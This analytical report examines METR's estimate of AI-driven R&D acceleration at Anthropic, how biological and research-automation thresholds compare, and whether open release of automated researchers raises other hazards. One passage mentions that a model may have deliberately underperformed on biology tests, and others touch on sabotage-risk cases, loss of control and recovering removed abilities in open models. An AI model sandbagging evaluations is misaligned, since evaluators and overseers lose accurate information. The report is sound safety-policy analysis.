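Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's data on training and computing power, saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. It published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

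Using Anthropic's index, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. After allowing for other uncertainties, METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 times. It concluded that the use of AI in research accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, and that growth in computing power did not explain the change.

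This is the best evidence so far that AI is already speeding up AI progress as a whole. METR looked at computing power separately, which addresses the gap in Anthropic's July argument. The evidence also covers a longer period than the jump to Mythos Preview, so one exceptional model affects it less.

Including unreleased models made a noticeable difference. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier, and a card for a Haiku model put it at roughly 1.7. In his view, the newer internal models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a one-off step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, though someone looking only at public models could still have argued this.

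Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress relative to what it would expect without significant help from AI, which need not be the old pace. If the old pace is 1, the actual pace is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI adds 0.72 and the pace without it would have been 1.18. Progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast as without AI (1.9 ÷ 1.18), which is less than a doubling. At 2.8, the top of the index's interval, the same calculation gives 2.1, just over the threshold.

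METR's central estimate is somewhat below an observed doubling caused by AI, and the upper end is above it. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed. Her view is easier to defend if expected progress also counts, as it does under Anthropic's wording. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR's report, based partly on what it expected from future models.

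The 1.9 figure could be too high because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff opinion does little to settle this. Diario Popular reports that in informal Slack polls, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR was already sceptical of such estimates because of its earlier trials of AI's effect on programmers.

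Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, but readers cannot check how METR reached those findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

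According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

### Why a large share of work can change the pace only a little

Speeding up part of a job leaves the rest taking as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

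1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k).

If the 26% of research work that Claude leads took no time at all, the remaining 74% would still have to be done, so the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Even a 69-fold improvement on one task makes little difference if that task took up a small part of the week.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the bottleneck. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports an eightfold increase in code output, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Engineers who can produce code with little effort will write some that they wouldn't have bothered with before.

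Computing power is a second limit, because AI researchers mostly speed up progress in algorithms. If computing power only tripled, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to reach the 81-fold scale-up that counts as doubling the pace of progress. Algorithms normally improve threefold a year, so a 27-fold improvement (3 × 3 × 3) would be three years of algorithmic progress in one.

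If algorithms improved in direct proportion to the speed of research, the 1.35-fold gain from the work Claude leads would raise the overall pace by less than 20%. Most of METR's estimated speed-up would then have to come from elsewhere, most plausibly from the much larger share of work that people and AI do together. METR found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. To double the overall pace by speeding up research, AI would need to make 90% of the work nearly four times as fast.

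The calculation is rough because it treats every hour of work as equally valuable and assumes researchers can always get the computing power to test their ideas. OpenAI expects computing power to become a bigger constraint as AI removes other bottlenecks. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company had also acquired much more computing power since 2025, so it can't credit the increase to agents alone.

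That month, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after signs of dangerous cyber capability, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models offset about 85% of the drop, which suggests that researchers had many other experiments waiting for computing power. Agents make the code for these experiments easier to write, but the company still lacks the computing power to run them all.

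### Whether the acceleration will continue

If AI makes researchers twice as productive and nothing else changes, progress speeds up once and then continues at the faster pace. It keeps accelerating only if better models add research ability faster than good ideas get harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) concluded that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. METR's estimate is consistent with this, because weak loops could still allow a one-off increase to 1.9 times the old pace. However, METR saw signs that autonomous contributions could soon become more important, and thezvi reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was or what it might have missed.

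More data would help, but perhaps not soon enough. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. The centre considers existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated research.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other things, the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. A steady shift from salaries to computing power would suggest that AI was replacing researchers, and would be harder to misjudge than a survey answer. It also proposes measuring whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Mint reports that, in Anthropic's first published figures on this, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company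 used for AI research in one week of July 2026, and about 12% of the portion used by AI-driven research. One week at one company does not establish a trend, but regular figures would show whether safety work was keeping up.

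## Whether biology came first because its bar was lower

Biology came first mostly because its bar was lower. Developers began taking precautions over biology about eighteen months before any of them said a model had reached a research-automation threshold, but the lower biological threshold required less capability from a model and less proof from its developer. When the bars are similar, biology's lead shrinks to less than a year, and on some tests research automation comes first.

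### What a model has to do, and what a developer has to prove

Anthropic's lower biological threshold concerns help for "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", so a model could cross it by making a single science graduate much more dangerous. The company's research threshold concerns the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers". Crossing it requires models to replace Anthropic's whole research staff at no more than five times the cost, or the company's overall progress to double.

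OpenAI's two High levels are more alike, since both concern assistance, but the baseline for biology is 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while the baseline for research is 2024, when OpenAI's staff could already use GPT-4. Three more years of AI progress therefore count towards the biological level.

The standards of proof for the two hazards also now differ. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic tested whether a model's abilities fell "sufficiently far below" the thresholds for both. Under the July 2026 version, the research threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is. The new version keeps some of the earlier caution, because it need only be "plausible" that automation caused much of the doubling. In August 2026, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe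 the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

If Anthropic had applied the standard it used for biology to AI research, it would have had to show that progress had not doubled. That would have been difficult after Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when its own trend estimates ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times the earlier pace. It could have pointed to internal measures showing a smaller effect, but outsiders couldn't check most of them. If those measures had not been enough to rule out a doubling, Anthropic would have treated the research threshold as reached about eleven months after the biological one.

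The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that Anthropic treated high scores differently in biology and in AI research. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would rule out the lower biological threshold and a score above 80% would count towards ruling it in. Opus 4.6 scored 79% and 90%, and Anthropic kept the stronger protections in place. The model also roughly reached the cutoffs set for ruling out the entry-level AI research threshold, but Anthropic concluded that those tests were no longer useful and surveyed its staff instead.

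However, Anthropic was nearly as reluctant to declare the upper biological threshold crossed as the AI research one. Opus 4.6 passed the rule-out marks on all six computational biology tasks, and the company still judged it to be below the upper threshold. So the difference in proof is partly between the lower biological threshold, which is easier to reach, and the two harder ones, rather than between biology and AI research.

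### Research under an assistance test

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for research if its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. If the assistant got as much done as the researcher, output per researcher would double.

That is also the median gain that Anthropic's staff reported from Opus 4.6, so at least half of those who answered put the model at or above a rough equivalent of OpenAI's High level. OpenAI first found that a released model met the High level nine months later. The staff estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. If all 16 people surveyed gave an estimate and only one said 700%, the other 15 averaged about 115%.

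This doesn't establish that Opus 4.6 would have met the level. METR distrusts such estimates, and Anthropic's staff may have been comparing their work with working without any AI, which is easier to beat than the 2024 baseline. But if the standard were "cannot rule out", as it was for biology, Opus 4.6 would have been a strong candidate.

The evidence is about as strong for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Its system card reports the same median staff estimate, 100%, and a higher mean of about 220%. The case for earlier models is weaker, and OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 below High. But if the research automation threshold were worded like the lower biological one, a model would cross it by significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree do AI engineering, compared with the tools of 2021. Models from 2025 would almost certainly qualify,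 because they could write and debug code and the novice would need a computer rather than a laboratory. Research automation would then have crossed its threshold at about the same time as biology, or earlier.

Anthropic's entry-level threshold was much stricter, because it required a model to do the whole job. Opus 4.6 falls short on the published evidence, but it was hard to tell by how much. Staff reported that it struggled to manage week-long tasks with the usual ambiguities and to weigh the organisation's priorities. On one coding test, Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. The model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set of tools, more than twice what it managed with the standard tools, so better tools might have closed some of the remaining gap. Anthropic described the model as in a "gray zone".

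Anthropic then took a precaution much like the one it had taken for biology with Claude Opus 4, a comparison the company made itself. For a model past the entry-level threshold, its policy required ASL-3 security and a case that the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own was acceptably low. Opus 4.6 already had the security, and on 10 February 2026 Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk meant to supply the case.

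Anthropic formally found that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research automation threshold, but in practice treated it as crossed, nine months after doing the same for biology. The usual eighteen-month figure makes biology's lead look about twice as long because it compares a precaution in biology with a finding that the research threshold had been crossed.

### Biology under an outcome test

Anthropic's current research threshold depends mainly on a result, the pace of progress. The closest equivalent in biology would be an actual attack. No AI-assisted mass-casualty biological attack is publicly known, so by this test biology has not reached its threshold, and research automation crossed first, in November 2026.

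The absence of attacks is weak evidence about what models can do, because attacks are rare anyway. Suppose that without AI there would be one every 20 years on average, and that AI doubles the rate. The chance of seeing none in eighteen months would be 93% without AI and 86% with it, so seeing none would hardly show whether AI had raised the rate. Developers also try to stop people from using their models for weapons, while they encourage their own staff to use them for research as much as possible. A model could therefore be equally good at both and produce results only in research.

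A fairer test compares AI's measured effects on real work in the two fields. The novice laboratory trial did not establish that AI helped, whereas METR put the speed-up at Anthropic at between 1.3 and 3 times. The laboratory trial used much older models, so this comparison somewhat favours AI research automation.

| Matched test | Biology | AI research | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant help that the developer cannot rule out | May 2025 | Probably by November 2025, perhaps earlier | Biology, or nearly a tie |
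| Doing the job without a person | No developer has declared it | Anthropic took precautions in February 2026 | Research |
| Measured effect on real work | Unclear in the 2025 laboratory trial | Clear in METR's October 2026 assessment | Research |
| Result in the world | No known mass attack | Anthropic declared its threshold met in November 2026 | Research |

The upper thresholds show a similar pattern. As of their September 2026 system cards, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had declared its upper threshold reached in biology or AI research. Anthropic declared its research threshold reached in November, but no upper biological threshold has been declared reached. For Opus 4.6, the evidence in the two fields had looked oddly similar. In a trial with 20 biology PhDs, those who had the model scored about twice as high on plans for novel biological work as those who did not, and the median research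 employee also reported a doubling. Anthropic judged that both results fell short of the upper thresholds.

Anthropic also expects AI research to be easier to automate than other fields. Its policy focuses on AI research partly because the field "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths", and the company uses it as an early warning for other kinds of research, including weapons development. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing several fields. If Anthropic is right, and the bar for automating research were the same in both fields, AI research would cross it before biology.

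### How Anthropic's research bar moved

| Date | Change to the research bar |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Early signs that a model could copy and sustain itself, tested with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, would require ASL-3 |
| October 2024 | These tasks become a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing; Anthropic adds a threshold for significantly advancing AI development |
| March 2025 | Anthropic splits that threshold into automating entry-level research and dramatically accelerating progress |
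| February 2026 | The entry-level threshold goes; the test of pace becomes two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
| April 2026 | Anthropic specifies a doubling of overall progress, not of researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | A steady or slowing overall pace no longer counts, however much AI contributes |

The October 2024 change may have had the most effect on which threshold was crossed first. Under the 2023 policy, either autonomy or biological misuse could trigger ASL-3. Anthropic then decided that the autonomous abilities it had first considered did not require ASL-3. By 2025, some critics thought Claude was about at the level of the old autonomy tasks. If they were right, Claude might have reached both thresholds at around the same time under the original policy.

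Anthropic did not give a specific reason for dropping the entry-level threshold, but in February 2026 it gave three general reasons for the rewrite. It had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels. Two weeks earlier, it had also complained that the assessments needed to rule out the entry-level threshold were "more subjective than we would like".

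Subjectivity is a poor reason to replace the entry-level threshold, because the new one requires Anthropic to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe. By July the company was admitting that the new threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A better reason is METR's point that progress could accelerate dramatically before AI fully automated anyone's job. But Anthropic could have addressed that by adding a test of pace and keeping the entry-level threshold.

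The April clarification made more difference than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic called the fix minor, but acknowledged that readers could have taken the February wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. In its own staff survey, the median estimate of the gain from Opus 4.6 was 100%, a doubling. Under the productivity reading, that result would have been evidence that the threshold was met on the day it took effect.

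The change also made the same model look safer. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic wrote that the margin to the entry-level threshold was unclear. That same month, but under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described the model as "far from" being able to fully automate research in key domains. Both statements can be true because replacing a whole field's researchers is much harder than replacing one junior researcher. But a reader of the risk report alone would not have learned how close the model was to the older threshold. In its original review of that report, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" risk rating based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

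Critics had already made the opposite complaint, that the entry-level threshold was too high. Some wanted Anthropic to require safeguards once models could do the two-to-eight-hour tasks, so that it could practise using them before it had an unlimited supply of automated researchers. They also pointed out that crossing the entry-level threshold would bring no new security, since ASL-3 was already in place.

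This last complaint makes it less likely that Anthropic dropped the threshold to avoid the requirements it triggered. The company had already met both, so crossing the threshold would have added little burden. Anthropic gained much more freedom at the higher research threshold, which had required security against state-backed thieves. That requirement became a recommendation to the industry. GovAI explains that Anthropic now commits, at its research threshold, to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap.

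Anthropic has also changed a biological threshold. In its trial of experts writing virus protocols, it changed the threshold for an important signal from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8 with Opus 4.6, after consulting experts who thought this better reflected the difficulty of real laboratory work. Mythos Preview later averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but not the new one. Anterola and colleagues write that AI companies have set thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification".

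### The bet on which would come first

Forecasters also had trouble with the shifting thresholds. *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, a question on the prediction site Manifold, let people bet play money on whether that system would qualify because of misuse rather than autonomy. They put the chance at 90%, although only 21 people had traded. Anthropic had restructured its policy since 2023, so an update in May 2025 tied the answer to the newer thresholds. For the answer to be misuse, Anthropic would have to *claim* that it had passed the threshold for biological and similar weapons before either the AI research threshold or the two-to-eight-hour one.

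Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month, and a trader asked whether this settled the bet. Another user called it "a bit dicey" but thought the bet was not yet settled, because Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold. This is the better reading of the rules, since Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution.

Someone who insists on a positive finding could say that AI research came first at Anthropic, although under a threshold that did not exist when traders placed their bets. In February 2026 Anthropic still described biology as a "zone of ambiguity", in which it could not make a strong argument that risks were low or that they were high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but it found the results ambiguous, and the models were out of date by the time the trial ended. Its firm declaration came in November and was about AI research.

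The 90% forecast was a reasonable guess about which safeguards Anthropic would activate first. It doesn't help much in deciding which ability arrived first, because traders had to predict the company's rules and judgements as well as what its models could do.

### The case for unequal bars

Developers have a good reason to be quicker to act on biology. If a company wrongly decides that a model is harmless, the first sign of the mistake could be a pandemic. Acceleration of AI research inside a company builds up over months, and the company can watch it and respond.

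A simple rule captures the argument. Let *p* be the chance that a model has crossed a threshold, *L* the loss if it has and the developer does nothing, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. Acting is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

Suppose that biological safeguards cost 1 unit and that missing a crossing does 1,000 units of harm. The developer should act once *p* exceeds 0.1%. Now suppose that missing a research crossing would do the same harm, but that the developer could avert 90% of it by noticing in time, leaving 100 units, and that the safeguards cost 10. The developer should then wait until *p* exceeds 10% (10 ÷ 100). These numbers are invented, but a lower bar for biology is plausible. Anthropic found the cost of ASL-3 reasonable, while the strongest security it has considered may be impossible without government help.

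The argument depends on companies noticing acceleration in time. OpenAI gives serious attention only to risks whose harms are "instantaneous or irremediable", as a pandemic's clearly would be. But it also includes self-improvement among these risks, and describes the danger as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration". Anthropic has admitted that it might not notice such an acceleration in time.

Waiting also becomes riskier as progress speeds up. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is whether models improve by a generation, such as from o1 to o3, about every four weeks for several months. If several months means three, OpenAI would have gone through about three generations of models before confirming this. At Anthropic's doubled pace, three months of waiting would bring only three extra months of progress. Waiting for proof is therefore easier to defend at Anthropic's threshold than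 at OpenAI's.

METR recommends watching earlier signs, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to AI research. The same rule also supports a lower research threshold with safeguards that take little effort, even if more burdensome ones should wait for stronger evidence. Anthropic produced one such safeguard, its report on sabotage risk, without first having to establish that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher.

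## Whether research automation leads to the other hazards

The claim that research automation is upstream of the other hazards could mean that it contributes to them, that it comes before them, or that limiting it would prevent them. The case for using the research threshold alone to govern open release depends on the last of these. Most of the arguments show only that automated research would contribute to the other hazards, which is easier to believe but implies much less.

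### What the order of events leaves standing

Research automation did not come before the other hazards. Anthropic took precautions over biology in May 2025, and OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks eleven weeks before it found that a released model met its High level for research. Much of biology's lead comes from its lower bar. Equal bars would change which threshold a model crossed first, but that wouldn't mean models needed automated research to become useful for biology or hacking. People built the models that raised both concerns, with growing help from AI.

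Automated research could still contribute to the other hazards, even before any model reaches a threshold. METR estimates that AI assistance has already sped up Anthropic's progress, and this speedup has probably made some dangerous abilities arrive sooner. Anterola and colleagues think automated research could also worsen loss of control and the concentration of power.

The record gives the most evidence against the idea that a research limit would prevent the other hazards. A developer whose only limit on open release was OpenAI's High level for research could have published GPT-6 Astra's weights in September 2026, even though OpenAI rated that model Critical for cyberattacks and applied its High safeguards for biology. A research limit therefore can't replace limits on hazards that models have already reached. It might still help with later ones, such as those at the upper biological threshold.

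Even then, limiting the release of weights would address only part of the danger. Automation speeds up research inside a company whether or not the company publishes its models. The company could also use its private automated researchers to build a specialised biological model and publish that. A limit based on the research threshold wouldn't prevent this, because the biological model couldn't do AI research.

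The added risk from open release comes from what people do with the model after downloading it. To turn its research ability into a new hazard, they would have to run it at scale, test their ideas, build a more dangerous model and get past barriers outside computing.

### Running the model at scale

Chan and colleagues estimate in their paper on an intelligence explosion that a leading AI company could run millions of expert-level automated researchers. If so, someone who downloaded the model and had a thousandth of the company's computing power could run thousands, about as many as the human researchers such a company employs. Someone with a millionth could run a few.

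A thousandth is within reach of many organisations. Barnett (2025) wrote in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that developers trained frontier models in 2025 with 10 to 100 times the capacity of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That implies 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a thousandth would be 10 to 100, which a university or start-up could own. Leading developers have more chips now, so a thousandth of their total is also larger. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes expertise as well as hardware.

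Today's open models are not expert researchers, and running more copies of them may not make up for that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) criticises earlier economic models for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than one outstanding researcher. In the paper's own economic model, AI does only the tasks it is capable of, and people have to do the rest. Someone who downloads an open model but has few skilled staff would soon get stuck on those remaining tasks.

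Tadepalli also distinguishes what a model can do from how efficiently it does it. If a model learns to do more kinds of research task, a downloader with a fixed set of chips has to spread those chips over more tasks and gains no extra automated workers. The automated workforce grows only if the model does more work per unit of computing power. A small actor would need to make the model more efficient as well as more capable, and would start with a much smaller workforce than a leading developer has.

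### The dispute over computing power

AI research requires computing power for experiments as well as for running automated researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, while final training runs used 10%.

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion think that a shortage of chips for experiments would stop it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out their case before arguing against it. The case depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can take the place of computing power. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and extra labour raises the pace of progress only up to a ceiling. When both have equal weight, that ceiling is

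2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

times the original pace. Economists have estimated a σ of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would put the ceiling at five or six. No number of brilliant AI researchers could then make progress ten times as fast without more chips. Forethought's author thinks σ is probably above 0.83 in AI research, for a ceiling of at least 32. One reason is that the economic estimates cover adding workers, but not making workers smarter or faster.

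Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research directly from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. Their simpler model counts all research computing power equally and gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace computing power. Their other model counts how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

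These results support opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one per company per year. They also assumed that every company's research used a third as much computing power as its training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year implies that research used nine times as much as training. The two sources may define training differently, and a constant error would drop out of the calculation. But if the ratio changed over the decade, both values of σ could be wrong, especially the one near zero.

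Much of the dispute is therefore about whether small experiments are informative enough. A Forethought paper argues that they must be, because algorithms have kept improving even though fewer near-frontier experiments are possible than ten years ago. The number has fallen because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, makes this reply look weaker. It suggests that much of the measured improvement may come from growth in computing power rather than from many separate innovations. If so, algorithms may have kept improving because training runs kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues report the Gundlach group's estimates as a 1.5-fold improvement a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, which would compound over three years to 3.4-fold and nearly 16-fold. Someone working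 with small models would see much less progress from the same ideas.

Barnett's evidence suggests that small experiments can produce many AI innovations. He catalogued 36 innovations used to train the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with only eight H100 chips, or with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2 in 2019. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind most language models, trained all their models on one machine with eight chips.

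But Barnett counted only reported experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that an idea holds at scale. The compute needed is also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s. A downloader could save much of this compute by copying published ideas, but copying would only help them keep up with the field.

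Even for a leading developer, the weight of computing power in research decides whether progress accelerates. The central estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, that Chan and colleagues cite run from 1.2 to 1.9. If σ is exactly 1 and the number of useful experiments is fixed, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion becomes

*r* × labour's weight > 1.

With equal weights, Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, and progress fades. They also considered giving computing power about two-thirds of the weight. That cuts the returns roughly threefold, to below 1, according to an automatically generated forum summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Forethought's author would reply that the number of experiments isn't fixed, because an algorithm that is twice as efficient allows twice as many experiments on the same chips. This restores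 the full value of *r*, provided that experiments on models of a given ability stay useful as the most advanced models improve.

Forecasts for leading developers vary accordingly, although they concern different events. A Forethought author gave a 10–40% chance that software alone would produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power within a year. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

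Tadepalli found an explosion in 49% of his simulations, but warns against reading this as a probability. He leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so his result describes what might happen if the sceptics are wrong about this constraint. Even then, his central estimate of the returns from efficiency is 1.07, barely above the 1 that an explosion requires. The returns from capability are much higher, at 3.45.

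Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently raised research productivity by about 9%, and that the gain per point would need to be 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. They think the gain per point is growing.

### What a smaller actor could achieve

All these estimates concern companies that keep the chips they have. A downloader usually has far fewer. For a rough idea of how much this matters, suppose that

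pace = √(research labour × computing power),

with both inputs set to 1 for a leading developer before automation. This is Whitfill and Wu's in-between case, where σ is 1, with equal weights. A downloader with a hundred times the labour and a thousandth of the computing power would progress at

√(100 × 0.001) = √0.1 ≈ 0.32

of the original pace. A year of their work would bring just under four months of progress.

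The result depends heavily on labour's weight. If labour has two-thirds of the weight, the pace is 100^(2/3) × 0.001^(1/3), or about 2.2 times the original. If it has only a third, which is close to Ho and Whitfill's alternative, the pace is about 0.05 times the original. The downloader matches the original pace when labour's weight is 0.6, and nobody has measured the weights well enough to say whether labour's is above or below that.

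If the inputs are complements, the downloader does worse. At a σ of 0.83, the bottom of the range favoured in Forethought's analysis, a hundred times the labour would produce only 2% of the original pace. Unlimited labour would produce only 3.2%, because the ceiling of 32 times the original pace falls in proportion to computing power.

Assuming a hundred times the labour is also generous, because automated researchers run on the same chips. If a leading developer could run about a thousand times as many automated researchers as the human researchers it now employs, in line with Chan and colleagues' estimate, a downloader with a thousandth of the chips could only match the developer's current human staff. The table uses that assumption. A pace of 1 is a leading developer's pace before automation.

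| Share of a leading developer's computing power | Automated researchers, compared with its human staff | Pace, labour weighted one-third | Pace, equal weights | Pace, labour weighted two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1,000 times | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| A tenth | 100 times | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| A hundredth | 10 times | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| A thousandth | Equal | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.1 |

The actual figures would be lower, because the table counts each chip twice, once for running AI researchers and once for experiments. It also leaves out duplicated effort and assumes expert-level models. Still, it suggests that a group trying to speed up AI progress with a downloaded model would need roughly 1% to 10% of a leading developer's computing power just to match that developer's old pace. Almost no one has that much except other AI companies, large technology firms and states.

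### Danger without matching the frontier

A downloader can do harm without matching a leading developer's pace, though. The calculation measures general progress, but an attacker may want only one ability that a published model lacks. They could try to restore an ability the model's developer removed, or train a narrow biological model. Either might take far less computing power than advancing AI in general. Barnett notes that developers generally use much less computing power for post-training, the adjustments made after a model's main training, than for the main training.

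There is some evidence that further training can restore an ability missing from an open model. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. The biosecurity review by Chan and colleagues (a different Chan) describes a later study in which researchers recovered a modest part of the missing ability through further training. They recovered an ability to make predictions, which is far short of designing a working pathogen. Still, the study shows that leaving out dangerous data is not enough by itself to keep an open model safe.

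This is a good argument against relying on a shortage of chips for protection, but it does little to support the claim that research automation leads to the other hazards. Human researchers did the work, and Evo 2 is a biological model that would be far below any research-automation threshold. A limit on research automation would not have stopped its release, though a limit on biological ability might have if testers had tried to restore what the developers left out.

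Automated research could make things worse by letting people without machine-learning skills do the same. But they would hardly need a model that can replace a company's research staff or double the pace of its research. A competent coding assistant might be enough, and many models below the research thresholds are that good, so the thresholds are too high to catch this use.

Creating a dangerous ability that no earlier model had would be harder than restoring one. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter elsewhere, and show that the narrow skills could accelerate without the broader ones. An AI can quickly check whether a change makes training more efficient, but checking whether a biological design works may require a laboratory test. GPT-6.2 Astra may fit this pattern, since its research gains came without better scores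 on OpenAI's High-level biology tests, though it may have deliberately underperformed on them.

Progress can also stall when AI improves only part of the training process. If two necessary steps cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by only half. Some steps are also near their limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses chips at 50% efficiency, where the efficiency can at most double.

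Forethought argues in a newsletter article that data shortages would not confine an acceleration to the data centre. If AI invents an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, the algorithm will very likely work on real-world tasks too, and AI can test it on the tasks available. This is plausible for abilities where some good data exist, but less convincing for the effects of a new pathogen, on which an attacker could have almost no data.

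### Barriers outside computing

Research skill carries over to cyberattacks more easily than to biology. A better hacking model can find and exploit flaws entirely on a computer, using much the same programming skills as AI research. So the claim that research automation leads to other hazards is most believable for cyberattacks, which have already reached OpenAI's top level. A limit based on research automation is too late to stop the first models at that level, though it might slow their successors.

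In biology, someone still has to do the physical work. Anterola and colleagues think the barriers to that work are still effective but eroding, and want them monitored.

Automated AI research could speed up that erosion by producing better design tools and better control software for laboratory robots. This would mostly help organised groups with a laboratory, which are also more likely to have the chips to run an automated researcher.

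### When open models would catch up

Leading developers will almost certainly have automated researchers before anyone can download equally good ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed models by about four months. Chan and colleagues cite this estimate when discussing how AI spreads.

A four-month lag could become a much bigger gap in ability if progress accelerates. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, a leading developer makes nearly eight months of old-pace progress in four months. At ten times the old pace, as in Chan and colleagues' scenario, it would make more than three years of old-pace progress in that time. Open developers might also fall more than four months behind, since they would have less computing power and would be competing against private automated researchers.

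Open release has almost no effect on whether AI research accelerates or how fast the leading developers go. They use their new systems internally first, on far more chips than almost any downloader has, so a limit on publishing weights would do very little to slow them.

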